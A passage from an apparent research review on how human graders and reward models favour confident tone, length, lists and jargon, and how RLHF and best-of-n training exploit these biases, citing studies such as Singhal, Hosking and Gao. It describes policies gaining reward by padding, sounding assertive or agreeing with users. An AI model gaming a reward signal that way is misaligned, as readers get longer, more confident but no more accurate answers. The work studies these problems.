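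This produced 1,500 outputs, which three groups of online workers graded. One group marked whether each output contained any of seven kinds of error, another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, and the third rated how assertive and how complex it was. Hosking and colleagues used separate groups because looking for particular errors affects how people score quality. They then checked 300 outputs for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

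The table gives the percentage of outputs marked as containing a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Online graders | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, but the online graders marked factual errors more than three times as often in the cautious outputs. The graders also missed more misrepresentations of the request, such as a summary that changed a detail of the article, in assertive outputs than in cautious ones. They marked this error in 2.6% of assertive outputs, while the researchers marked it in 19.3%. For cautious outputs, the graders marked it in 8.5% and the researchers in 14.6%.

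Even without any added instruction, the graders marked only about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by their pay, they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 per pair of outputs and a median of over £13 an hour, which works out at under three minutes for a typical pair.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how tone could affect the marking of errors. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed graders a model output written for a different request. Graders rightly marked these outputs as irrelevant. They also marked them as less factual, even though their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts. A confident tone could have the opposite effect, creating a good impression that makes errors seem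 less likely.

### How far the results can be trusted

The main weakness is that the researchers acted as the experts. They knew what they were testing and could probably guess the hidden instruction from the tone, so they may have looked harder for errors in assertive text. They acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The samples are also small. If the 300 outputs were spread evenly across the five conditions, each percentage is based on 60 outputs at most, and the gap between 24.6% and 12.5% is about eight outputs.

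The online graders marked fewer factual errors in assertive text, and this finding does not depend on the researchers' check. The check is needed only to show that the graders were mistaken, rather than correctly reporting that the assertive outputs had fewer errors. Even if both tones had the same error rate, the graders' marks would still be biased in favour of the assertive one.

The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison, and report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions. But the remaining outputs come from requests that a model answered even when told to pretend not to know the subject, and these requests may have been easier than average.

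The cautious outputs that did answer also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which is probably why the researchers found fewer errors in them. When asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model wrote that it knew little about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A grader would have reason to mark that answer down for describing the wrong drink, regardless of how confident it sounded.

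Hosking and colleagues also compared the ratings of tone with separate ratings of quality. Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Different people supplied the two sets of ratings, so these correlations could not have come from a generous grader giving high marks for everything.

However, the correlations don't show whether assertive wording made outputs seem better or better outputs seemed more assertive. The second possibility is quite likely because graders had to answer "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and an output can be persuasive because it is good. Graders also tended to rate simple outputs as less assertive, so some of the 0.53 correlation for complexity may be due to assertiveness.

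The comparison of error rates is better evidence of confidence bias than either correlation, because the researchers controlled the instructions. It shows that telling a model to sound sure can lower the number of errors graders report, but not how much of the drop comes from tone alone. Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with rewritten explanations suggests that tone causes at least some of it.

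### Hedging in preference data

If graders distrust hedging, it should appear more often in the outputs they reject. Zhou and colleagues checked this in four public datasets used to train an open reward model, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. They searched the texts for hedges and strengtheners (phrases such as "I'm certain").

Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Graders therefore chose about 47% of the texts that contained a hedge, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so graders chose about 48% of the texts that contained one. On these figures alone, graders disliked both hedges and strengtheners, and disliked hedges only slightly more.

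In direct comparisons, graders chose hedged texts 8% less often than texts with strengtheners such as "I'm certain", and 9% less often than plain texts. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that graders are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of explicit certainty. This fits the finding that readers already treat plain statements as confident, so that strengtheners add little.

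This preference may not be a bias, because the datasets do not record whether each text was right, and hedged answers may be wrong more often. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on exam questions, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, so a grader who rejects hedged answers from such models would often be rejecting wrong ones. One of the four datasets also appears from its name to be synthetic, so its labels may not reflect human choices.

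A small preference in the data can accompany a large difference in reward. The open reward model gave plainly worded openings an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for those with strengtheners and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged wording corresponds to choosing the plain version 997 times in 1,000. But Zhou and colleagues scored incomplete answers, such as "I think it's" without the name of a capital city, and a reward model trained on full answers may score these oddly. The figures are therefore not a reliable measure of how strongly the model penalises a hedge in a full explanation.

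### Whether confident wording reflects the model's certainty

Relying on a model's tone would make sense if the model sounded more confident when it had better grounds. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) measured this relationship in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 to judge whether politicians' statements were true, explain its judgement and score its uncertainty. They then adjusted the scores to match actual accuracy more closely and called the result internal certainty, although it is still based on the model's self-reports.

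A version of GPT-4o trained to imitate human ratings measured how assertive a text sounds. Its scores agreed fairly well with 1,868 ratings from 467 people in the United States, with a rank correlation of 0.593.

The rank correlation between assertiveness and internal certainty was only 0.054 in this survey sample (the paper also gives it as 0.064), so readers could infer almost nothing about the model's certainty from the tone of these explanations. The survey's design would have weakened any link between the two, because GPT-4o had rewritten two-thirds of the explanations to sound either more or less assertive, while the certainty score still belonged to the original judgement.

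For explanations at the middle level of assertiveness, which includes the originals, the correlation between tone and certainty was 0.140. In the paper's main analysis, which used GPT-4's explanations before any were rewritten for the survey, it was 0.3. The link is therefore weak but probably real, at least for this model and this kind of question.

A correlation also shows only whether the two measures rise and fall together. A model could sound more assertive whenever it was more certain and still sound far too assertive at every level of certainty.

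### Technical language

The evidence on jargon is more mixed. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to use technical terms had no significant effect on how many factual errors online graders marked. The researchers themselves found errors in 18.6% of the technical outputs and 25.0% of the simple ones, so graders would have been right to trust the technical outputs more. But the difference is only about four outputs, too few to conclude that technical writing is generally more accurate.

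Complex language may have hidden another fault, repetition, from online graders. They marked it in 3.2% of outputs both with the complex instruction and with no instruction. The researchers found it in 15.2% of outputs with the complex instruction and 5.1% with no instruction. Readers may not notice that a text is repeating a point when it uses a different technical term each time.

Research on explanations written by humans gives more reason for concern. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one that only restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned the brain without adding anything to the argument. Laypeople and students taking a neuroscience course found the circular explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain,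 but experts did not.

In a follow-up, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found that longer explanations were more satisfying, and that irrelevant neuroscience had an effect beyond the added length. People who compared two explanations side by side, as graders do, usually picked the good one, but had trouble when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. A plain reference to the brain had the same effect as technical terms.

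*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) found the opposite effect for long words. Across several experiments, needlessly complex wording made people think the writer was less intelligent. In one experiment, replacing words in university application essays with longer synonyms made readers less willing to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer attributed this to the extra effort of reading the text.

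Oppenheimer made the same content harder to read, while the neuroscience studies added an apparent extra reason in language readers could follow. Oppenheimer's readers judged the writer, whereas readers in the neuroscience studies judged how satisfying the explanation was, and these judgements can differ. Neither group was asked to judge whether an answer was correct.

A model giving the false explanation about 2,047 could add that 3, 7, 31 and 127 are called Mersenne primes, which is true and easy to read but doesn't support the answer. Based on the neuroscience results, this might make the explanation more convincing by suggesting that a theory supports it. Replacing "prime" with "indivisible except by unity and itself" would probably make it less convincing. A test of technical vocabulary in grading therefore has to specify what the added words do. The pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues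 built to vary jargon test graders' choices more directly than either line of research does.

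## How a reward model learns length and style from graders' choices

Graders are most likely to judge an answer by its length and wording when they can't check it. Preference pairs don't record whether the grader could check the answer, so a reward model learns from both kinds of choice together. Suppose graders compare 1,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect explanation. They recognise the correct one in 600 pairs and choose it. In the other 400 they can't tell which is correct, and they choose the longer explanation three times in four. Suppose also that length is unrelated to correctness, so the correct explanation is the longer one in half of the 600 pairs and half of the 400.

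The longer explanation wins 300 of the 600 checked pairs (50%) and 300 of the 400 pairs that nobody could check (75%). Its overall win rate of 60% therefore understates the preference for length in the unchecked pairs.

A reward model that can recognise the correct explanation in the same 600 pairs, and in no others, can predict the graders' choices in those pairs from correctness alone. In the other 400, it can use only length. The longer explanation's 75% win rate in those 400 pairs gives it a score advantage of about 1.1, as with the two explanations of 2,047. The overall win rate of 60% would give an advantage of only ln(600/400), or about 0.4.

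Learning to favour length even makes this reward model look better on a common test, which measures how often a reward model predicts graders' choices on new pairs. Using length, it predicts 90% of them (all the checked pairs and three-quarters of the rest). Without length, it does no better than chance on the unchecked pairs and predicts only 80% overall. But it gives the correct explanation the higher score in 80% of pairs either way.

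A more capable reward model would only partly solve the problem. Suppose it could identify the correct explanation in all 1,000 pairs, but couldn't tell which ones the graders had been able to check. Graders chose the correct explanation 90% of the time when it was the longer one and 70% of the time when it was the shorter one. To best fit those figures, the model would add about 1.5 to an explanation's score for being correct and still add 0.67 for being longer, because the graders' choices depended on length.

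### When fitting the choices can separate quality from length

A reward model can also learn to prefer longer responses from graders who have no such preference. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens in a simplified form of DPO, a method that skips the separate reward model. The simplified form amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of features, some of which make a response better while the rest are spurious.

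At the first training step, each feature gains weight in proportion to the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen explanations are 40 words longer on average, length gains weight at once, whatever the reason for the difference. Later steps can correct this, so Moya and colleagues also worked out where training ends. In their approximation, the final weights θ satisfy

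Σθ = (2/β) μ

where μ lists the average differences between chosen and rejected responses, Σ records how the differences in each feature vary together, and β is the price of departing from the starting model. They prove that length generally ends up with some weight if chosen responses are longer on average, or if differences in length tend to accompany differences in quality.

However, the reward model gives length no weight if graders choose on quality alone, the model can measure quality as well as they can, and quality and length sometimes vary separately. Under these conditions, the two effects in the equation cancel. Explanations rarely meet all three conditions. For example, even if every grader follows a proof and ignores its length, a model that can't follow the proof may use length as a stand-in for rigour.

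Moya and colleagues also trained small neural networks on synthetic preferences and then reversed the link between the spurious features and quality. The networks chose correctly in only about 25% of the reversed pairs, and adding more training data of the same kind did not raise that figure.

The researchers also trained a language model to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and renovation year were correlated with the better hotel in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on pairs similar to the training data, 74% when the researchers suppressed this correlation, and 64% when they reversed it. The model relied partly on the irrelevant details even though the data always included the three attributes that mattered.

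### Varying one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, described earlier, can be used to compare reward models with people on one feature at a time. The features were length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena for length, structure and jargon. For sycophancy they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and for vagueness they used 100 questions about language-processing research.

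They tested four open reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs, called Skywork, and reported two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the exaggerated version the higher score. The same measure for people is the share in which the majority chose that version.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose differently. Despite the name, it measures disagreement and has nothing to do with stated confidence.

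A reward model can choose responses with a given trait about as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual pairs. For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time and the reward models chose it slightly less often, yet the two disagreed on 40.6% of pairs.

For length, people chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the reward models chose it in 60.1%. People's preference for the shorter version can be consistent with the evidence that longer answers usually win, because the instruction for the longer version was to add length and change nothing else. That tends to produce padding, while a naturally longer answer often contains more content.

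When choosing between a technical and a plain version, people chose the technical one in 20.9% of pairs and the reward models chose it in 47.5%. People clearly disliked jargon, while the reward models had almost no overall preference. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Picking the technical version at random 47.5% of the time would have produced disagreement on about 49%, so there is no sign that the models' choices tracked when people would accept jargon. Always choosing the plain version would have cut the disagreement to 20.9%.

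Reward models and people also disagreed on more than half of the pairs testing vagueness, with the reward models choosing the vague version about 61% of the time. They disagreed least about structure, on only 12.6% of pairs. The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as graders. The models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness, and they chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

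### Why the reward models and the people differ in sign

Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. Since people slightly disfavoured the features on average and the reward model favoured them, the model was not simply copying or exaggerating graders' habits.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response in a pair used a list format, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, whereas people shown the rewritten pairs rejected the response with jargon about four times in five.

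The most likely explanation is that jargon in the training data often accompanied something useful, such as expert knowledge, and rewriting separated the two. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that people notice a feature more when it appears in isolation. The labels may have favoured the knowledge, while the reward models also learned to reward the jargon, which, like the feature in the proof example, the graders never wanted.

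The same explanation doesn't work for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length had about the same correlation with the labels in their training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version, so the reward models had no obvious surplus of longer chosen responses to learn from. However, Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues showing that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds rewards correlated with length in open reward models, including one from the Skywork family.

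The paper does not test two possible explanations. Length may have helped a response win when quality was equal, but a simple correlation would hide this effect if many of the long responses were also worse. Alternatively, the language models underlying the reward models may have already associated length with quality.

It is also unclear whose preferences the training data contain. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels as human, but *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, lists only 7,221 of about 80,000 pairs as coming from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human labels. Another part comes from four Magpie datasets, which language models generated entirely. Some of the difference in sign could therefore have existed between AI graders and people before these reward models were trained. The experiment is convincing evidence that reward models can depart from human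 choices, but weaker evidence that training on human choices causes them to.

### Small samples and machine rewriting

The length comparison uses 89 pairs, because Bharadwaj and colleagues left out those where the human judges tied or split three ways. The judges chose the longer version in 30 of the 89. A rough 95% interval for that share is 24% to 44%, well below the reward models' 60.1%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

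The labels for individual pairs are much less reliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 1 when all three judges chose the same version and as two-thirds when only two did. Judges choosing between the two versions at random would average 0.75. The actual judges averaged 0.72 for length and 0.77 for jargon, although some of the splits may include a vote for a tie. Overall, the judges modestly preferred the shorter version, but they agreed very little about which pairs it was better in. A reward model that always chose the shorter version would have disagreed with the majority on a third of the pairs.

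Judges also had little time. The researchers expected a comparison with a written justification to take three to four minutes and paid $1 for it. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness comparisons because the questions required specialist knowledge. They knew what the experiment was testing and could probably recognise the vague version.

GPT-4o wrote every response, and its rewriting limits how far the results apply to ordinary text. For jargon, one instruction was to use advanced terminology suited to technical readers, and the other was to use common words a non-expert could easily understand. In the sample pair, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Members of the public would naturally prefer the plain version. The result fits Oppenheimer's finding about needlessly long words, but it is little evidence of whether a few familiar technical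 terms could make a weak explanation more convincing.

The structure pairs may also be flawed, because the appendix prints an instruction to remove agreeable language in place of the one to remove structure. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, some of the plain versions may have kept their lists.

### Repairing the reward models with counterfactual pairs

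Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the excess preferences with further training. They found pairs in which neither response showed a given feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to exaggerate that feature, keeping the original winner as the preferred response. They trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, adding ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs to the sets for structure and jargon.

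The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Preference for the exaggerated version | Disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Nearly all the improvement was on vagueness and jargon, and the vagueness result depends on the researchers' own judgements.

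For length, the reward models chose the longer version much less often after the repair, about 45% of the time, but their agreement with people barely improved. The intervals for length, sycophancy and structure all include zero, so the data are compatible with a small improvement or decline in each. The intervals may be wider than necessary, because they were calculated as if the results before and after the repair came from separate samples, when both came from the same pairs.

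Agreement probably got worse for structure because the reward models already favoured structured versions about as much as people did, and the repair reduced that preference. It probably got worse for sycophancy for the same reason, since the reward models already favoured it slightly less than people did.

The repair can overshoot like this because it always puts the feature in the losing response. In Moya and colleagues' terms, that lowers the average difference μ for the feature. The new pairs therefore teach the reward model to penalise lists, when the aim was to teach it to ignore them. Before using this method, a developer needs human judgements of controlled pairs to find out how much people like the feature.

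Pooling the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness gave similar results to treating them separately. The reward models' preference for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. Their preference for length fell to 45.2%, still well above the human figure of 33.7%. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average.

### What different preference datasets reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets for any features that predicted the labels, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance and looked at one training collection. Movva, Milli and colleagues converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one response's numbers from the other's, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network describes each difference using a few items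 from a learned list, here about four out of 32. A language model then described each item in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers dropped descriptions that failed a check on new pairs.

Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen. They held the difference in word count constant, so the effects below are not just effects of length.

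| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |

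Graders favour formatted responses fairly consistently, but they don't consistently favour a confident tone. PRISM's graders, who discussed contested subjects such as abortion and religion, marked down definitive opinions. They also marked down refusals to express a view, by 14 points. A reward model trained on PRISM could learn to favour balance, while one trained on the Reddit data could learn to favour certainty. Movva and colleagues point out that developers often mix such datasets, and that standard methods cannot represent the conflict. An average can also hide disagreement within a single dataset. For example, they estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's graders preferred paragraphs to lists.

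These features account for a good part of what a reward model learns. On average, using them to predict the labels gave about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that a fully trained reward model achieved. Many of them are substantive, such as directly answering the question, which was among the strongest. The share was only 30% for HH-RLHF, possibly because choices there depended more on details of the prompt, which this method mostly ignores.

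The study can't show whether the dislike of hedging in HH-RLHF is a confidence bias, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, and because their features predict choices without necessarily causing them. Graders may have disliked hedged responses because the responses gave no useful information. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could still learn to penalise any expression of doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

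A reward model could learn a preference that graders didn't mean to express. Community Alignment found that responses emphasising environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the graders described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the examples, someone asks what to wear to a formal event or how to build a website, and one response includes a lecture on sustainability. The graders probably disliked these responses because the advice was irrelevant. A reward model trained on their choices might penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

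Whether a dataset can keep a reward model from learning to favor length and style depends on which responses graders compare. PRISM drew its responses from 21 different models, and they differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked a single model for responses with diverse values, which gave more variety in content and less in style. Movva and colleagues' method can reveal such differences before anyone pays for labels. A developer could use it to check whether pairs of explanations include short ones that are thorough and long ones that are not. A reward model needs such examples to learn to distinguish length from thoroughness.

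## What training against a biased reward model does to explanations

A biased reward model affects what people read only when a developer uses its scores to train a policy or to choose among outputs. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy described earlier gives each output y the probability

P_trained(y) ∝ P_start(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the output's score, β is the price of departing from the starting model, and ∝ means "proportional to".

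Suppose a starting model writes explanations whose lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model adds 0.01 to the score for every token. Multiplying that distribution by e^(0.01 × length/β) gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean that is higher by

0.01 × 50² / β = 25/β tokens

The mean rises by 50 tokens to 250 when β is 0.5, and by 250 tokens to 450 when β is 0.1. The starting model would reach 450 tokens about once in 3.5 million attempts. The rise depends on how much the starting model's lengths vary, because the formula only reweights what that model already writes. If the standard deviation of those lengths were 10 tokens, the mean would rise by 10 tokens when β is 0.1.

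Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every reward score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of explanations identically, yet training against them can produce explanations of very different lengths.

Now suppose the reward model also gives one extra unit for being correct. A hundred extra tokens earn the same amount, so a wrong explanation of 300 tokens scores as highly as a correct one of 200. Whether training makes explanations less accurate depends on how length and correctness go together in the starting model:

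- If they are unrelated, training raises both. At β = 0.5, the odds that an explanation is correct go up about sevenfold.
- If the wrong explanations start out 100 tokens longer on average, the two rewards cancel, and the share of correct explanations stays the same at any β.
- If the wrong ones start out 150 tokens longer and half of all explanations are correct, the correct share falls to 27% at β = 0.5 and to under 1% at β = 0.1.

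The average reward rises in all three cases, so a developer who watched only the reward could not tell them apart.

### The same pressure from best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling exploits the same bias by selecting longer explanations. Suppose explanation lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model scores explanations only by length, with longer ones scoring higher. The best of 8 samples will then average 271 tokens, and the best of 1,000 will average 362.

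Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measure how far best-of-n moves from the starting model with the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives a KL of 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The trained policy in the length example has a KL of 0.5 at β = 0.5 and 12.5 at β = 0.1. Best-of-n would need about 730,000 samples per question to reach 12.5, so in practice it can't exploit a length bias as far as training can. But the two methods can exploit a bias to different degrees at the same KL. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward.

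### How much of the reward gain came from length

Researchers had noticed before 2023 that RLHF made outputs longer, but they mostly dismissed this as an artifact of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm at the time. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, made the first thorough study of the cause. They trained LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from early 2023, in three settings:

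- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to general questions, with labels from human graders.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A language model wrote both replies, and the prompt determined which one counted as preferred, for instance by asking for an unhelpful reply.

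PPO raised the reward in every setting and also made the outputs longer. To separate the two effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. The weighted average of those differences estimates how much the reward would have risen if lengths had stayed the same.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
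| Mean length before PPO, tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO, tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore trained another policy with three times the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. In that run, 15.1% of the reward gain was not due to length, but the total gain was much smaller, at 0.20. On Stack, the outputs were already close to the maximum length before training, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

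Extra text can be useful even when a gain is attributed to length. One WebGPT question asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and added a paragraph of reasons. One reason was that the magnetic force between the two metals makes them separate. This is false, because the magnet attracts the iron and leaves the aluminium. A hurried grader could easily miss this new error in an otherwise better answer.

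### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. The reward was highest at a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and fell steadily on either side. They also tried taking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the results with the starting model's ordinary outputs on 500 prompts per setting. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons won, with the mean length in tokens in brackets.

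| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58 (230) | 58 (257) | 63 (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56 (118) | 59 (252) | 64 (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53 (167) | 58 (248) | 51 (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48 (141) | 57 (249) | 52 (117) |

The length formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because the simulated annotators were biased towards length. But on WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight outputs produced longer text than the length formula did and won only about half the time, so the annotators were not simply choosing the longer text.

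Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. The starting model is very unlikely to produce repetitive padding, so a policy penalized for departing from that model has to lengthen its answers in more natural ways, such as adding description. The runs without a penalty are consistent with this, since they produced longer outputs that won less often on WebGPT and RLCD. None of these comparisons tested whether the added material was true.

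### Why Singhal and colleagues blamed the reward model

Outputs could get longer because of PPO itself or because of the reward it maximises. Singhal and colleagues first tried to stop this by changing PPO. They tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, and replaced outputs that exceeded a length limit. Most of these changes made outputs shorter than standard PPO did, but still longer than the starting model's, and all of them lowered the reward. Training failed in two settings with the length penalty and in two with the length limit.

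In one of these runs, on WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the mean output length from 230 tokens to 128, yet annotators still preferred the shorter outputs 49% of the time. Most of the 130 tokens that PPO had added therefore made almost no difference to their preferences.

The reward models' scores depended strongly on length. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and score within sets of eight outputs for the same prompt. It averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The preference data favored length much less strongly, and the longer output was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs, respectively. On WebGPT, the reward model predicted 61.5% of choices, less than six percentage points better than always picking the longer output.

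Researchers tracked the reward model's predictions for each pair over several rounds of training to see how a mild preference became such a strong correlation. For most pairs, the two scores stayed close, which means the model had learned little about why one output won. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer output, including when graders had preferred the shorter one. This resembles the earlier example, in which the reward model relied on length for the 400 pairs that graders could not check.

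Changing the preference data had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter outputs won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this removed the correlation between length and reward, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203). The annotators preferred these answers to standard PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. Adding pairs whose rejected output was a good answer to a different question worked better for the reward models. Their correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy, but the policies still wrote longer outputs than the starting model.

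A further run, using a reward model trained to prefer harmless outputs, supports the diagnosis. That reward model had a correlation with length of about −0.3, and PPO against it did not lengthen the outputs, so PPO doesn't always make a model write more.

### How far the 2023 results still apply

Singhal and colleagues used small models by current standards and judged the final outputs with simulated annotators that relied on OpenAI models from 2023 or earlier. Training reward models on the larger LLaMA-2 13B improved accuracy only slightly, but model size may matter more over a wider range. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, as did models that stayed closer to their starting point.

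That paper studied DPO and similar methods that skip the reward model. Skipping it does not remove the problem, since DPO also raised the mean length in experiments by Singhal and colleagues, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Newer reward models still tend to give longer responses higher scores, though perhaps less strongly. Lamparth and colleagues tested five on the AlpacaEval requests and found an average absolute correlation of 0.316 between score and length. This figure pools different prompts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found within prompts.

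Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B against a recent Skywork reward model. Without a length penalty, its stated confidence and its accuracy on factual questions stayed the same. Adding a penalty shortened its responses but raised its confidence, which a later section examines. Hosking and colleagues saw early signs that training on human feedback had made Llama 2 more assertive than its quality justified, so the effect on confidence probably varies with the reward model and the data.

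### When more optimisation makes outputs worse

In the length example, suppose extra length helps readers up to about 300 tokens and wastes their time after that. Then the run with β at 0.5 improves the explanations, while the run with β at 0.1 makes many of them worse, although both use the same reward model. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation and measured how it develops.

Asking people to judge outputs at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. It first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results well:

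best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores started to fall at a larger d.

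Gao and colleagues think the fall occurs mainly because optimisation produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers are always better may score longer answers higher at any length. They mention seeing this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

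Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given KL distance from the initial policy. Its effect was like stopping training early, though they warn that the result could be sensitive to their training settings. Singhal and colleagues got better results with a penalty, which seems to conflict with this finding, but their run without one may have been optimized too far.

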